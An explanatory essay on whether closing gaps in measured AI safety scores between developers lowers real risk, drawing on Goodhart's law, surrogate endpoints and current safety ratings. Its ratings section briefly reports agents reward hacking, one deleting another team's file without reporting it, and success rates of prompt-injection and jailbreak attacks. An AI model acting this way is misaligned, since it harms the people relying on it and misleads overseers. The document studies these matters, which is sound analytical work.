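# Does Equalising a Measured Safety Score Across AI Developers Reduce the Risk?

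## What is measured, what is at risk, and what equalising means

Companies that build large artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how carefully they test those systems, guard them against misuse and prepare for accidents. Regulators, customers and independent researchers have begun to score these differences, and often find some developers well ahead of others. The gap would close if the lower-scoring developers caught up or if every company met the same standard. Whether this would make the industry safer, as many people assume, depends on what the scores measure and how the gap closes.

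People ultimately care about the underlying risk, meaning the probability of a serious harm together with its size. The harm might be a criminal using a model to mount a large cyberattack, or a model acting outside its operator's control. Nobody can measure this risk directly, and for the gravest harms there are few or no past cases to count. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of a serious incident each year and another has a 5% chance. If incidents are independent, there is a 54% chance that neither company will have had one after ten years, and an observer could not then tell the companies apart by their records. Closer monitoring of systems already in use would help, but there is not much of it. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that testing before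 release had become sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped.

People therefore use a safety proxy, something measurable that stands in for safety they cannot observe directly. One kind is an expert grade, which a panel awards after reading evidence about a company's practices, as in the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Another is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model responds as the testers want. Assessors may also give a company credit for its published policies, such as a written promise to test for certain dangers before a release. A fourth proxy is resistance to misuse, the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests, including those from a "red team", a group of people who try to trick it into complying.

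In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes different ways a proxy can fall short of what it stands for. It may measure only some of the features that matter, as a step counter does for health. It may measure all of them but combine them too simply. Or it may measure something that is unimportant in itself but tends to accompany what matters. AI safety proxies have all these weaknesses. A test of whether a model refuses questions about explosives covers one danger among many. An overall grade that gives six topics equal weight will mislead if one topic accounts for most of the harm. A written policy prevents nothing merely by existing, but assessors count it because they expect companies that write such policies to be more careful. Neth does not conclude that proxies are useless, since they let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure,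 as it is for AI safety.

Equalising means reducing the differences between developers' scores on a proxy. The low scores can rise, all scores can move towards the average, or the high scores can fall. Hardly anyone proposes lowering the high scores, but that will happen if a leading company cuts its safety spending because its rivals spend less.

A floor is a minimum score or practice that every developer must reach. It is related to equalising but distinct from it, because developers remain free to differ above the floor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who uses a floor. The regulator has a true goal, G, but lacks the knowledge to act on it, and so relies on a measure, M, and permits only states of the world in which M is at least some threshold, c.

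### An example with two developers

In an invented example, Developer A scores 80 out of 100 on a safety test and has a 1% chance of a serious incident in any year, while Developer B scores 60 and has a 5% chance. The measured gap of 20 points would fall to zero if B rose to 80, if both moved to 70, or if A fell to 60.

Assume for now that the score predicts the risk perfectly and linearly, with each point lost adding 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an incident. A score of 70 then corresponds to a 3% chance. Adding the two developers' chances gives the expected number of incidents per year, which is easier to read as a number per hundred years.

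| Change | A's score | B's score | Gap | Expected incidents per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 | 20 | 6 |
| Both at 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 2 |
| Both at 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 6 |
| Both at 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Floor of 70 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 4 |

A tie at 80, 70 or 60 closes the gap completely, but the expected harm is five times as great at 60 as at 80. The floor leaves half of the original gap open, yet it produces fewer incidents than a tie at 70. So a wider gap can go with a lower risk, even on the generous assumption that the test works perfectly.

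The result for a tie at 70 assumes that risk falls in a straight line as the score rises. If each extra point instead cut the risk by the same percentage, a developer scoring 70 would have about a 2.2% chance of an incident each year, and the pair would have about 4.5 expected incidents per hundred years instead of 6. B's improvement would then outweigh A's decline. Whether moving everyone to the middle helps therefore depends on how risk changes with the score, which in practice nobody knows with any precision.

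### Why people want equal scores

Part of the appeal of equalising scores is comparability. Gasser and colleagues observe that regulators want definite thresholds, policymakers ask for indicators they can interpret, the public wants clear judgments, and organisations choosing between AI tools want similar ratings for all of them. These are reasons for a common scale rather than for equal scores, since A and B can be compared at 80 and 60. But once a common scale exists, someone will ask why B is allowed to score 60, and a regulator with a threshold can turn the comparison into a requirement.

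Another motive is fairness between competitors. Safety work costs money and delays releases, which puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do it. A shared requirement removes that disadvantage, which is one attraction of common commitments such as the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six American technology companies signed in September 2026. But a shared requirement can still be unfair. A large company's legal department might easily handle a documentation requirement that would use up most of a small company's safety budget. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) lists fairness among the properties that a good metric needs and divides it into separate questions: whether the metric is commensurate with the actual goals, whether it benefits some groups disproportionately, and whether the behaviour it encourages imposes burdens elsewhere.

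A comparison also puts pressure on the worst performers. In the example, B accounts for five of the six expected incidents. Bringing B up to A's level removes four of them, while making A perfectly safe would remove only one. Improving the worst performers can therefore reduce risk substantially, which is a good reason to care about gaps, but it only supports closing them by raising the low scores.

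### The three links

So far the score and the risk have moved together by assumption. Without the assumption, three links must hold before anyone can rely on equalising to reduce the risk:

1. Equal scores mean similar true safety.
2. Raising a score raises true safety.
3. Safer individual developers lower the total risk.

The links can fail separately. Suppose that B reaches 80 through honest work and that its yearly chance of an incident falls from 5% to 4%. B's score and its true safety have both risen, and the expected total for A and B has fallen from six incidents per hundred years to five. Yet B is still four times as likely as A to have a serious incident, and a customer who sees 80 beside both names will think they are equally safe. The test lacks validity, which is the degree to which a score reflects what people take it to measure.

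In other cases the score is informative until someone acts on it. Manheim gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions they ask. The students then ask questions that get in the way of learning. The teacher's mistake was to assume that more questions would produce more learning just because the two went together. Something similar could happen with written safety policies. If careful developers tend to publish them, a policy is decent evidence of care. But once assessors award points for policies, B can hire a consultant to draft one and raise its score from 60 to 80 while its 5% chance stays the same.

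Maximising a measured score can also do harm, depending on the starting point. Neth shows this with a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. Total value is the sum of two goods, x and y, which Neth takes to be happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and resources are limited so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. Only x is measured. A person who maximises x ends with about 4.25 of x and none of y, for a total of about 4.25. This is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each, a total of 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved more generally that when every good uses up resources, maximising a proxy drives everything the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible level.

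Here x can stand for the safeguards that a test covers and y for those it misses. Pressing for a higher score would improve safety somewhat at a developer that had been neglecting both, but reduce it at one that had been doing both well. The toy model cannot show how often real companies are in either position. It does suggest that a push for higher scores could make B safer while making A less safe, and that the average of their scores would not show this.

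Total risk can rise even when every measured improvement is real. Suppose there is a third developer, C, which nobody scores and which has a 5% yearly chance of an incident. Together the three can expect 11 incidents per hundred years. B then improves its defences, and its chance falls from 5% to 1%, the same as A's. If the people who used to misuse B's model move to C's and push C's chance up to 10%, the expected total rises to 12.

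Even when all the links hold, equalising scores can have a bad result. If changes in the score reflect changes in safety, lowering A's score from 80 to 60 does the harm shown in the table.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The link between raising a score and raising safety has been studied at length because it tends to weaken just when people start to depend on it. This tendency is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its link with the goal once people are rewarded for the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, in a paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. He wrote, as quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant, that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In a short note on the law's history, McIntyre (2000) explains that this happens in monetary policy because financial institutions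 can easily devise new types of assets. If a central bank restricts one kind of deposit because its growth has tracked inflation, banks can offer customers a similar product that the official count leaves out.

Campbell's law comes from the study of social programmes. The American psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. His example was school achievement tests, which he thought valuable while teachers aimed at general competence and harmful once the scores became the aim. The standard reference is Campbell (1979), *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, but he issued the paper in December 1976 and presented a version at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, so Manheim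 and Garrabrant think he arguably has precedence over Goodhart.

The two laws are often confused, but they describe different losses. Manheim explains that Goodhart was concerned with inference breaking down when the rules of a system change, and Campbell with metrics distorting behaviour and inviting exploitation. For developer B, Goodhart's worry is that an observer can no longer infer from a score of 80 what they once could. Campbell's is that the safety work deteriorates. Engineers who once investigated odd behaviour in the model now spend their weeks preparing for the test, and the chance of an incident rises from 5% to 6% while the score improves.

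The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people know as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was rewording Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her subject was the official auditing of British universities, and Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, argued that audit does more than monitor an institution and can endanger its life.

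The popular wording of Goodhart's law is more absolute than Goodhart's original, which described a tendency. Manheim and Garrabrant, who divide the phenomenon into four forms, hold that its importance depends on how much power people direct at optimising the proxy. A score that researchers consult out of curiosity should therefore stay more reliable than one that decides who wins a government contract. By the same reasoning, a campaign to equalise scores tends to make them less reliable, since its purpose is to make companies change their scores.

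Gasser and colleagues go further and list narrowing variance across high-performing systems as a warning sign that a metric may no longer track what it was meant to track. Their other warning signs include abrupt saturation of a benchmark and gains on a test that real-world outcomes do not match. They recommend that oversight bodies regularly check whether a metric is still valid. If A and B both reach 80, B may have become as safe as A, or the test may no longer be able to distinguish them. Determining which has happened requires evidence from outside the test.

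## What equal scores leave unexplained

When two developers get the same score on an imperfect test, part of the difference in their true safety remains. How much remains depends on the correlation between score and true safety, written ρ (rho). A correlation of 0 means that score and safety have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that the score predicts safety exactly.

Take a large field of developers, each with a score S and a true level of safety T, and rescale both to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture, because it is roughly how far a typical developer lies from the mean. The best straight-line prediction of T is ρ times S, which gives

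T = ρS + e

where e is the part of true safety that the score does not predict. Since e does not correlate with S, the variances add up: 1 = ρ² + Var(e). Developers with identical scores share the same ρS, so they can differ only in e, and the variance of e is 1 − ρ².

If ρ is 0.6, then 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the original variance in true safety remains among developers with the same score. The standard deviation falls only to √0.64, or 80%, of its original value.

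| Correlation (ρ) | Variance remaining | Standard deviation remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% |

A score that has a correlation of 0.6 with safety is still useful. If scores and safety both follow a bell curve, someone who picks the higher-scoring of two random developers will pick the safer one about 70% of the time. But if the two developers have equal scores, that person can't use the scores to tell which is safer, and the difference in safety is likely to be almost as large as between any other two developers.

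The formula holds if the relation between score and safety is a straight line and the spread around the line is the same at every score. If the spread varies, 1 − ρ² is still right as an average over all scores, but it can be badly wrong at a particular one. Developers scoring 95 might be almost equally safe, or they might differ widely if some earned the score through excellent engineering and others by practising for the test. If the relation is a curve, the score predicts safety better than a straight line fitted to it would, and 1 − ρ² overstates the variation in safety that remains.

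For AI developers, ρ is unknown because estimating it would require a measurement of true safety. ρ also depends on which developers are compared. Suppose it is 0.6 across the whole field, and a smaller group's scores have half the standard deviation. If the regression line and the spread around it are the same, the correlation within that group is about 0.35. A test that separates careful developers from careless ones may therefore help little in ranking the leaders.

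### Observing equal scores and forcing them

These figures describe developers who happen to have the same score, so by Goodhart's law they can mislead when someone has pushed developers to the same score.

We can write the score as S = T + U, where T is true safety, now in points, and U is everything else that affects the score, such as familiarity with the question format. In the earlier example, let A have 80 points of true safety and B have 60, with U at zero for both. If B closes the gap by adding 20 points to T, its yearly chance of a serious incident falls from 5% to 1%. If it adds the 20 points to U instead, the chance stays at 5%, and if it splits them evenly between T and U, the chance falls to 3%. B's published score is 80 in all three cases.

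Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "metric manipulation" for setting a measure without affecting anything else. They imagine a teacher who changes students' grades, which teaches the students nothing and makes the grades useless as a measure of what they have learned. B did much the same in the earlier example when it hired a consultant to draft its safety policy.

The same point applies to a whole field of developers. Suppose their scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and U averages zero and is uncorrelated with true safety, T. If the correlation between scores and T is 0.6, T has a standard deviation of 6 and U has a standard deviation of 8, because their variances add up to the variance of the scores (36 + 64 = 100).

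| Situation | Average true safety | Standard deviation of true safety |
|---|---|---|
| The whole field, before any change | 60 | 6 |
| Only those who already score 80 | 67.2 | 4.8 |
| Everyone moved to 80 through U | 60 | 6 |
| Everyone moved to 80 through T | 80 | 8 |

Developers who already score 80 are safer than average, but not by the full 20 points. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure, because choosing developers with high scores also means choosing developers with high U. If everyone reaches 80 through changes in U alone, the scores become identical but true safety doesn't change.

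In the last row, developers reach 80 by real safety work. Their average true safety rises to 80, but they differ more in true safety than before. A developer with a U of +8 can stop at 72 points of true safety, while one with a U of −8 has to reach 88. The developers are much safer overall, which matters most, but a customer who treated them as interchangeable would be making a bigger mistake than before.

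### Measurement invariance

So far U has been random. In practice it may differ systematically between companies, so that the same score means different things at A and B. A test has what psychologists call measurement invariance when people with the same true level have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. For developers, this requires the distribution of S for a given T to be the same at every company. Without invariance, as *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables* explains, a difference between groups may arise only because the test measures different attributes in each. By the same reasoning, companies with equal scores may differ in T.

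Differences in training alone can make equal scores mean different things. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for tests designed specifically for AI, warns against assuming invariance (that a test measures the same thing in each language model), because developers train models to different degrees on different data. For example, a simple average over legal and chemistry questions can favour a model that is strong in law even if it is much worse at chemistry.

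The products may also differ in who uses them and how often. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In those about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave answers below the "good" threshold 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated about 46,200 such conversations a month for the OpenAI model and 2,300 for the Anthropic one, and put the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from the Anthropic one. These are rough estimates of exposure, not counts of harm, but they show that models with equal failure rates can pose very different risks. The OpenAI model had about 20 times as many conversations but only 14 times the potential harm, which implies that the Anthropic model's answers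 fell further short on average.

Disclosure habits affect any grade that relies on what companies publish. A company that documents all its tests can earn more points than one that runs the same tests without disclosing them, or fewer if assessors penalise the failures it admits. Reporting conventions also affect grades. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey with an audit of ten language models, lists differences in prompts, judges and the number of attempts an attacker is allowed among the limits on comparing models. Suppose two developers each report that their model withstood 90% of attacks, but one allowed a single attempt per attack and the other allowed ten. If the attempts are independent, the first model fails on about 10% of individual attempts and the second on only about 1%.

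The meaning of a safety score also depends on how capable the model is. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 may be more dangerous than GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, because it can help with tasks such as weapon design that GPT-2 cannot. A model that complies with 2% of dangerous requests does little damage if its answers are useless, but is a serious problem if they work.

Researchers can test for some of these differences by matching models on overall performance and then comparing them question by question. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) did this with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and found that OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall tendency to refuse still differed on a handful of items. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched the models on narrower kinds of request, so matching on a single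 total may have caused them.

Passing such a test would not prove that the two scores mean the same thing. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a commentary on a checklist for psychological questionnaires, argues that measurement invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. It is not sufficient because something that affects all the items equally goes undetected. If B's model has learned to recognise the style of a safety test and so does better on every question, a question-by-question comparison will not reveal it. Invariance is not necessary, on this view, because items may legitimately work differently in different groups. A question about computer code could reasonably be a harder test for a coding assistant than for a general chatbot. The objection is a good reason not to treat invariance as proof of validity, but anyone who takes two scores of 80 to mean equal safety still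 needs some argument that the scale is the same for both companies.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Medicine provides the strongest evidence that improving a measure can make the real outcome worse. Waiting for deaths takes years and requires many patients, so researchers often rely on a surrogate outcome, an intermediate measurement used in place of the final one. Researchers once used heart rhythm as a surrogate for survival after a heart attack.

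Doctors had plausible reasons to expect that drugs that suppress extra heartbeats would save lives after a heart attack. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many survivors have extra beats that begin before the heart has filled with blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* quotes an account by Howick in which these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping effectively. Doctors also knew that survivors with extra beats were at greater risk of sudden death.

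The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered an initial phase by the end of March 1989, in which doctors tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine). The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75%. Only these patients, whose treatment had already succeeded as judged by the surrogate, went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo and compared their survival.

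The organisers stopped giving encainide and flecainide after an average follow-up of ten months, because 7.7% of the patients taking them had died, against 3.0% of those on placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. Other heart problems killed 17 and 5. Events that patients survived, such as fainting or a second heart attack, were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who watched only for these would have had no warning. The researchers could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

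Patients who naturally had few extra beats tended to live longer, but CAST showed that reducing extra beats with these drugs did not have the same effect. A surrogate score that predicts a good outcome when it occurs naturally may not do so when an intervention produces it. CAST does not show that extra beats are harmless or that the drugs are dangerous for everyone, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the trial's findings to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

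### When a surrogate is valid

A few months before the first CAST results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Under his definition, a surrogate must give a valid test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the true outcome. Treatments must have the same effect on the surrogate exactly when they have the same effect on the outcome.

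He turned this into two working criteria. The surrogate must carry information about the outcome, so that patients with different surrogate measurements face different rates of, say, death. It must also capture the whole effect of the treatment. In a simplified version of his notation,

λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

where λ is the rate of the outcome at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. Once a doctor knows S, learning which treatment a patient received should not change the predicted death rate. Prentice also had to exclude cases in which a treatment changes the surrogate in ways that exactly cancel out in their effect on average risk.

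The second criterion must have failed in CAST. If extra beats had captured the drugs' whole effect on survival, and fewer extra beats meant a lower death rate, then patients on the drugs would have died less often. For AI developers, the criterion requires that two companies with the same score have the same chance of an incident however they obtained the score, and B's 20 points of U violate that requirement.

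The criterion for a valid surrogate can be hard to meet even when the surrogate is apparently obvious. Prentice considered evaluating breast cancer screening programmes by diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out pose almost no danger, but narrow enough that the cancers it includes are equally deadly in screened and unscreened women. A regulator who counted "serious" AI incidents in place of catastrophes would have the same difficulty defining "serious".

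Later statisticians found the criteria insufficient. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that a surrogate can satisfy them without a causal link between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, because the two may share causes that the statistical model leaves out. *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* calls the criterion itself the fundamental problem.

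The most troubling possibility is the surrogate paradox, which Chen, Geng and Jia named in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). A treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paper showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets several of the formal definitions that statisticians had proposed.

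In 2013 Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways the paradox can arise, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents them as questions to ask about any surrogate. The treatment might harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the CAST drugs presumably did. The surrogate and the outcome might be correlated only because something else causes both, just as careful management might produce both good scores and few incidents. Or the treatment might improve the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome in a different group.

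Finally, a rule can raise the average score and still increase the total risk, even if an extra point for every developer would reduce the average risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that eight developers make narrow customer-service chatbots, for which a higher score does not change the chance of a serious incident. Two others make powerful general models, for which each extra point cuts the yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points. A new reporting rule leads the eight to raise their scores by 20 points each, but it takes engineers away from safety work at the other two, whose scores fall by 5 points each. The average score rises by 15 points, yet the yearly chance of a serious incident rises by one percentage point at each of the two general-model developers, which adds two expected incidents per hundred years.

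Surrogates can still work for some comparisons. Prentice thought that a series of blood pressure readings might stand in for coronary heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure. He considered the same readings unlikely to suit comparisons of drugs that lower cholesterol, which can affect the heart by another route. He therefore doubted that anyone would find a surrogate valid for every treatment, and defined validity relative to the treatments being compared.

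By analogy, equal scores are most informative when developers have raised them by the same kind of work on a known cause of harm. If A and B both repair a weakness that criminals have used to extract dangerous instructions, and the test checks for that weakness, a tie is good evidence that both have dealt with it. The evidence is much weaker if A repaired the weakness and B trained its model to refuse the test's particular questions. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions that rule out the paradox and that researchers can test on observed data. For common harms such as fraud, regulators could collect data and try a similar test. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they would have to rely on their understanding of how the score relates to the harm.

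## What current AI safety ratings measure

AI safety ratings assess either companies or models. A company rating grades how a developer works, based mostly on documents, while a model rating measures how often a model does something harmful in a test. The two use different evidence and can rank the same developer very differently, although people often read both as rankings of safety.

### The AI Safety Index

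The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
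| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark scores, user privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The company's published plan for finding and limiting severe risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very powerful AI, monitoring of models in internal use |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary commitments, lobbying |

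Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark results. Most of the others concern what a company does, publishes or has signed.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, other organisations' benchmarks and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. A panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

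Indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so reviewers decide which matter most. This lets them discount a policy that a company ignores, which a checklist would not do. Meta's written whistleblowing policy earned reasonable marks, for example, but reviewers lowered its grade because the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. But reviewers may weigh the same evidence differently, as the institute acknowledges, and outsiders cannot check how much they do because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

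The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges limits in its evidence. Companies control what they disclose, so it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. The institute cannot assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely publish that information. It also cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

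Missing evidence is especially hard to interpret at the bottom of the ranking. When the reviewers assessed whistleblowing at the least documented companies, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation. The lack of reports could mean that employees speak up freely or that they are too frightened to speak.

### How the grades changed in seven months

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), used evidence up to 8 November 2025 and covered the same companies except Mistral. The scores follow the American grading scale, on which 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

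| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

The gap between the highest and lowest of these eight scores grew from 1.69 to 2.19, and their average fell from about 1.56 to 1.39. The gap grew because the top three scores barely changed while most of the lower ones fell, with DeepSeek's and xAI's falling the most.

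It is less clear that those companies became less safe. The institute added two indicators, both in Current Harms, while two of the eight earlier reviewers left and one new reviewer joined. Suppose all seven reviewers graded every domain, and one was a full letter grade stricter than the person they replaced. Every company's score would then fall by a seventh of a point, or 0.14, close to the actual average fall of 0.16. Uniform strictness would not explain why the top three held steady and Meta rose, but a reviewer who was strict only about missing evidence could lower the grades of the least open companies without affecting the leaders' grades.

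Answering the survey may also have affected the grades. Meta answered it in 2026 but not in 2025, and its Information Sharing grade rose from D− to D+. xAI did the reverse, and its grade fell from C to D. One of the ten indicators in that domain is whether the company completed the survey, and the answers can supply evidence for other domains too. Both changes also had other reasons. For example, Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, and reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Still, a company can gain some credit by completing the survey, which makes its practices easier to assess without making them safer.

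An overall score can also hide changes in individual domains. Anthropic's overall score changed by 0.01, yet its grade changed in all six domains. Risk Assessment fell from B to C+ and Information Sharing from A− to B+, while the other four each rose by one step. Safety Frameworks was among those that rose, even though a reviewer criticised the company for weakening its pledge to pause development. Meta's overall score rose while its Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D−.

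Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. On the 2026 scorecard, OpenAI drops from C+ to C after losing 0.03 points, apparently because a C+ begins at 2.3. A difference that small could easily come from the change of panel rather than from a change in OpenAI's safety practices.

### Ratings based on tests of models

Two model ratings appeared on 1 December 2026. One is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models to find their weaknesses. Gray Swan's researchers write the tracker's 17 benchmarks, run new models on them and publish each model's results, but keep the questions private so that they stay out of training data. The table shows some results for three models released in November. Lower numbers are better.

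| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The misuse columns give the chance that an attacker gets past the model's safeguards and obtains help with a chemical or biological weapon in a single attempt. Even when this chance is small, repeated attempts make success more likely. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 15 would succeed at least once about 19% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, and about 59% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon.

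Reward hacking means cheating on a task to appear to have completed it. The test puts an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

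Gray Swan's results also show that a company average can hide large differences between its models. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another Google DeepMind model, in 18.6%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer couldn't learn about these differences from Google DeepMind's C in the AI Safety Index. However, the index does consider whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a dangerous release, which no test of a model can reveal.

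The second model rating is the Safety Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations of how models respond to harmful and harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests, so the index also gives credit for answering harmless ones. The final score is a weighted average of the two rates, with more weight on refusing harmful requests.

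Two models can therefore tie while differing greatly in how often they comply with harmful requests. Suppose refusing harmful requests has two-thirds of the weight and answering harmless ones has a third. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 89.3. A model that refuses 90% and answers 88% gets the same score, although it complies with ten times as many harmful requests. A combined score makes sense for a business that wants a product to be both useful and safe, but someone who cares only about misuse needs the refusal rate by itself.

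Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking and the sexual abuse of children. For now it leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but a model could score well and still manipulate its users.

The index also treats open and closed models differently. It tests closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever filters the developer has in place. It tests open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without separate safety filters, since an attacker could leave them out. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a determined criminal could do with each model, but a hospital that runs an open model behind a good filter may be safer than the model's score suggests.

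### Where the ratings disagree

Some of the ratings have the same leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in the AI Safety Index, and their models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's test of reward hacking. Their safeguards also held in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI in which breaking the safeguards on models from xAI and Google cost under $300 each.

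Developers rank differently on other tests. The AI Safety Index gives Google DeepMind 2.01 and xAI 0.65, but iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than xAI's Grok 4.7 (62.8% against 50.9%). Google did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Attackers took control of Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases, slightly less often than they did with Anthropic's models. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since the evidence for the AI Safety Index ends in June and some of these models came out later.

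Investors have had a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies and found that correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Differences in measurement, where agencies used different indicators for the same attribute, accounted for 56% of the divergence. Differences in scope, where agencies included different attributes, accounted for 38%, and differences in weights for the remaining 6%.

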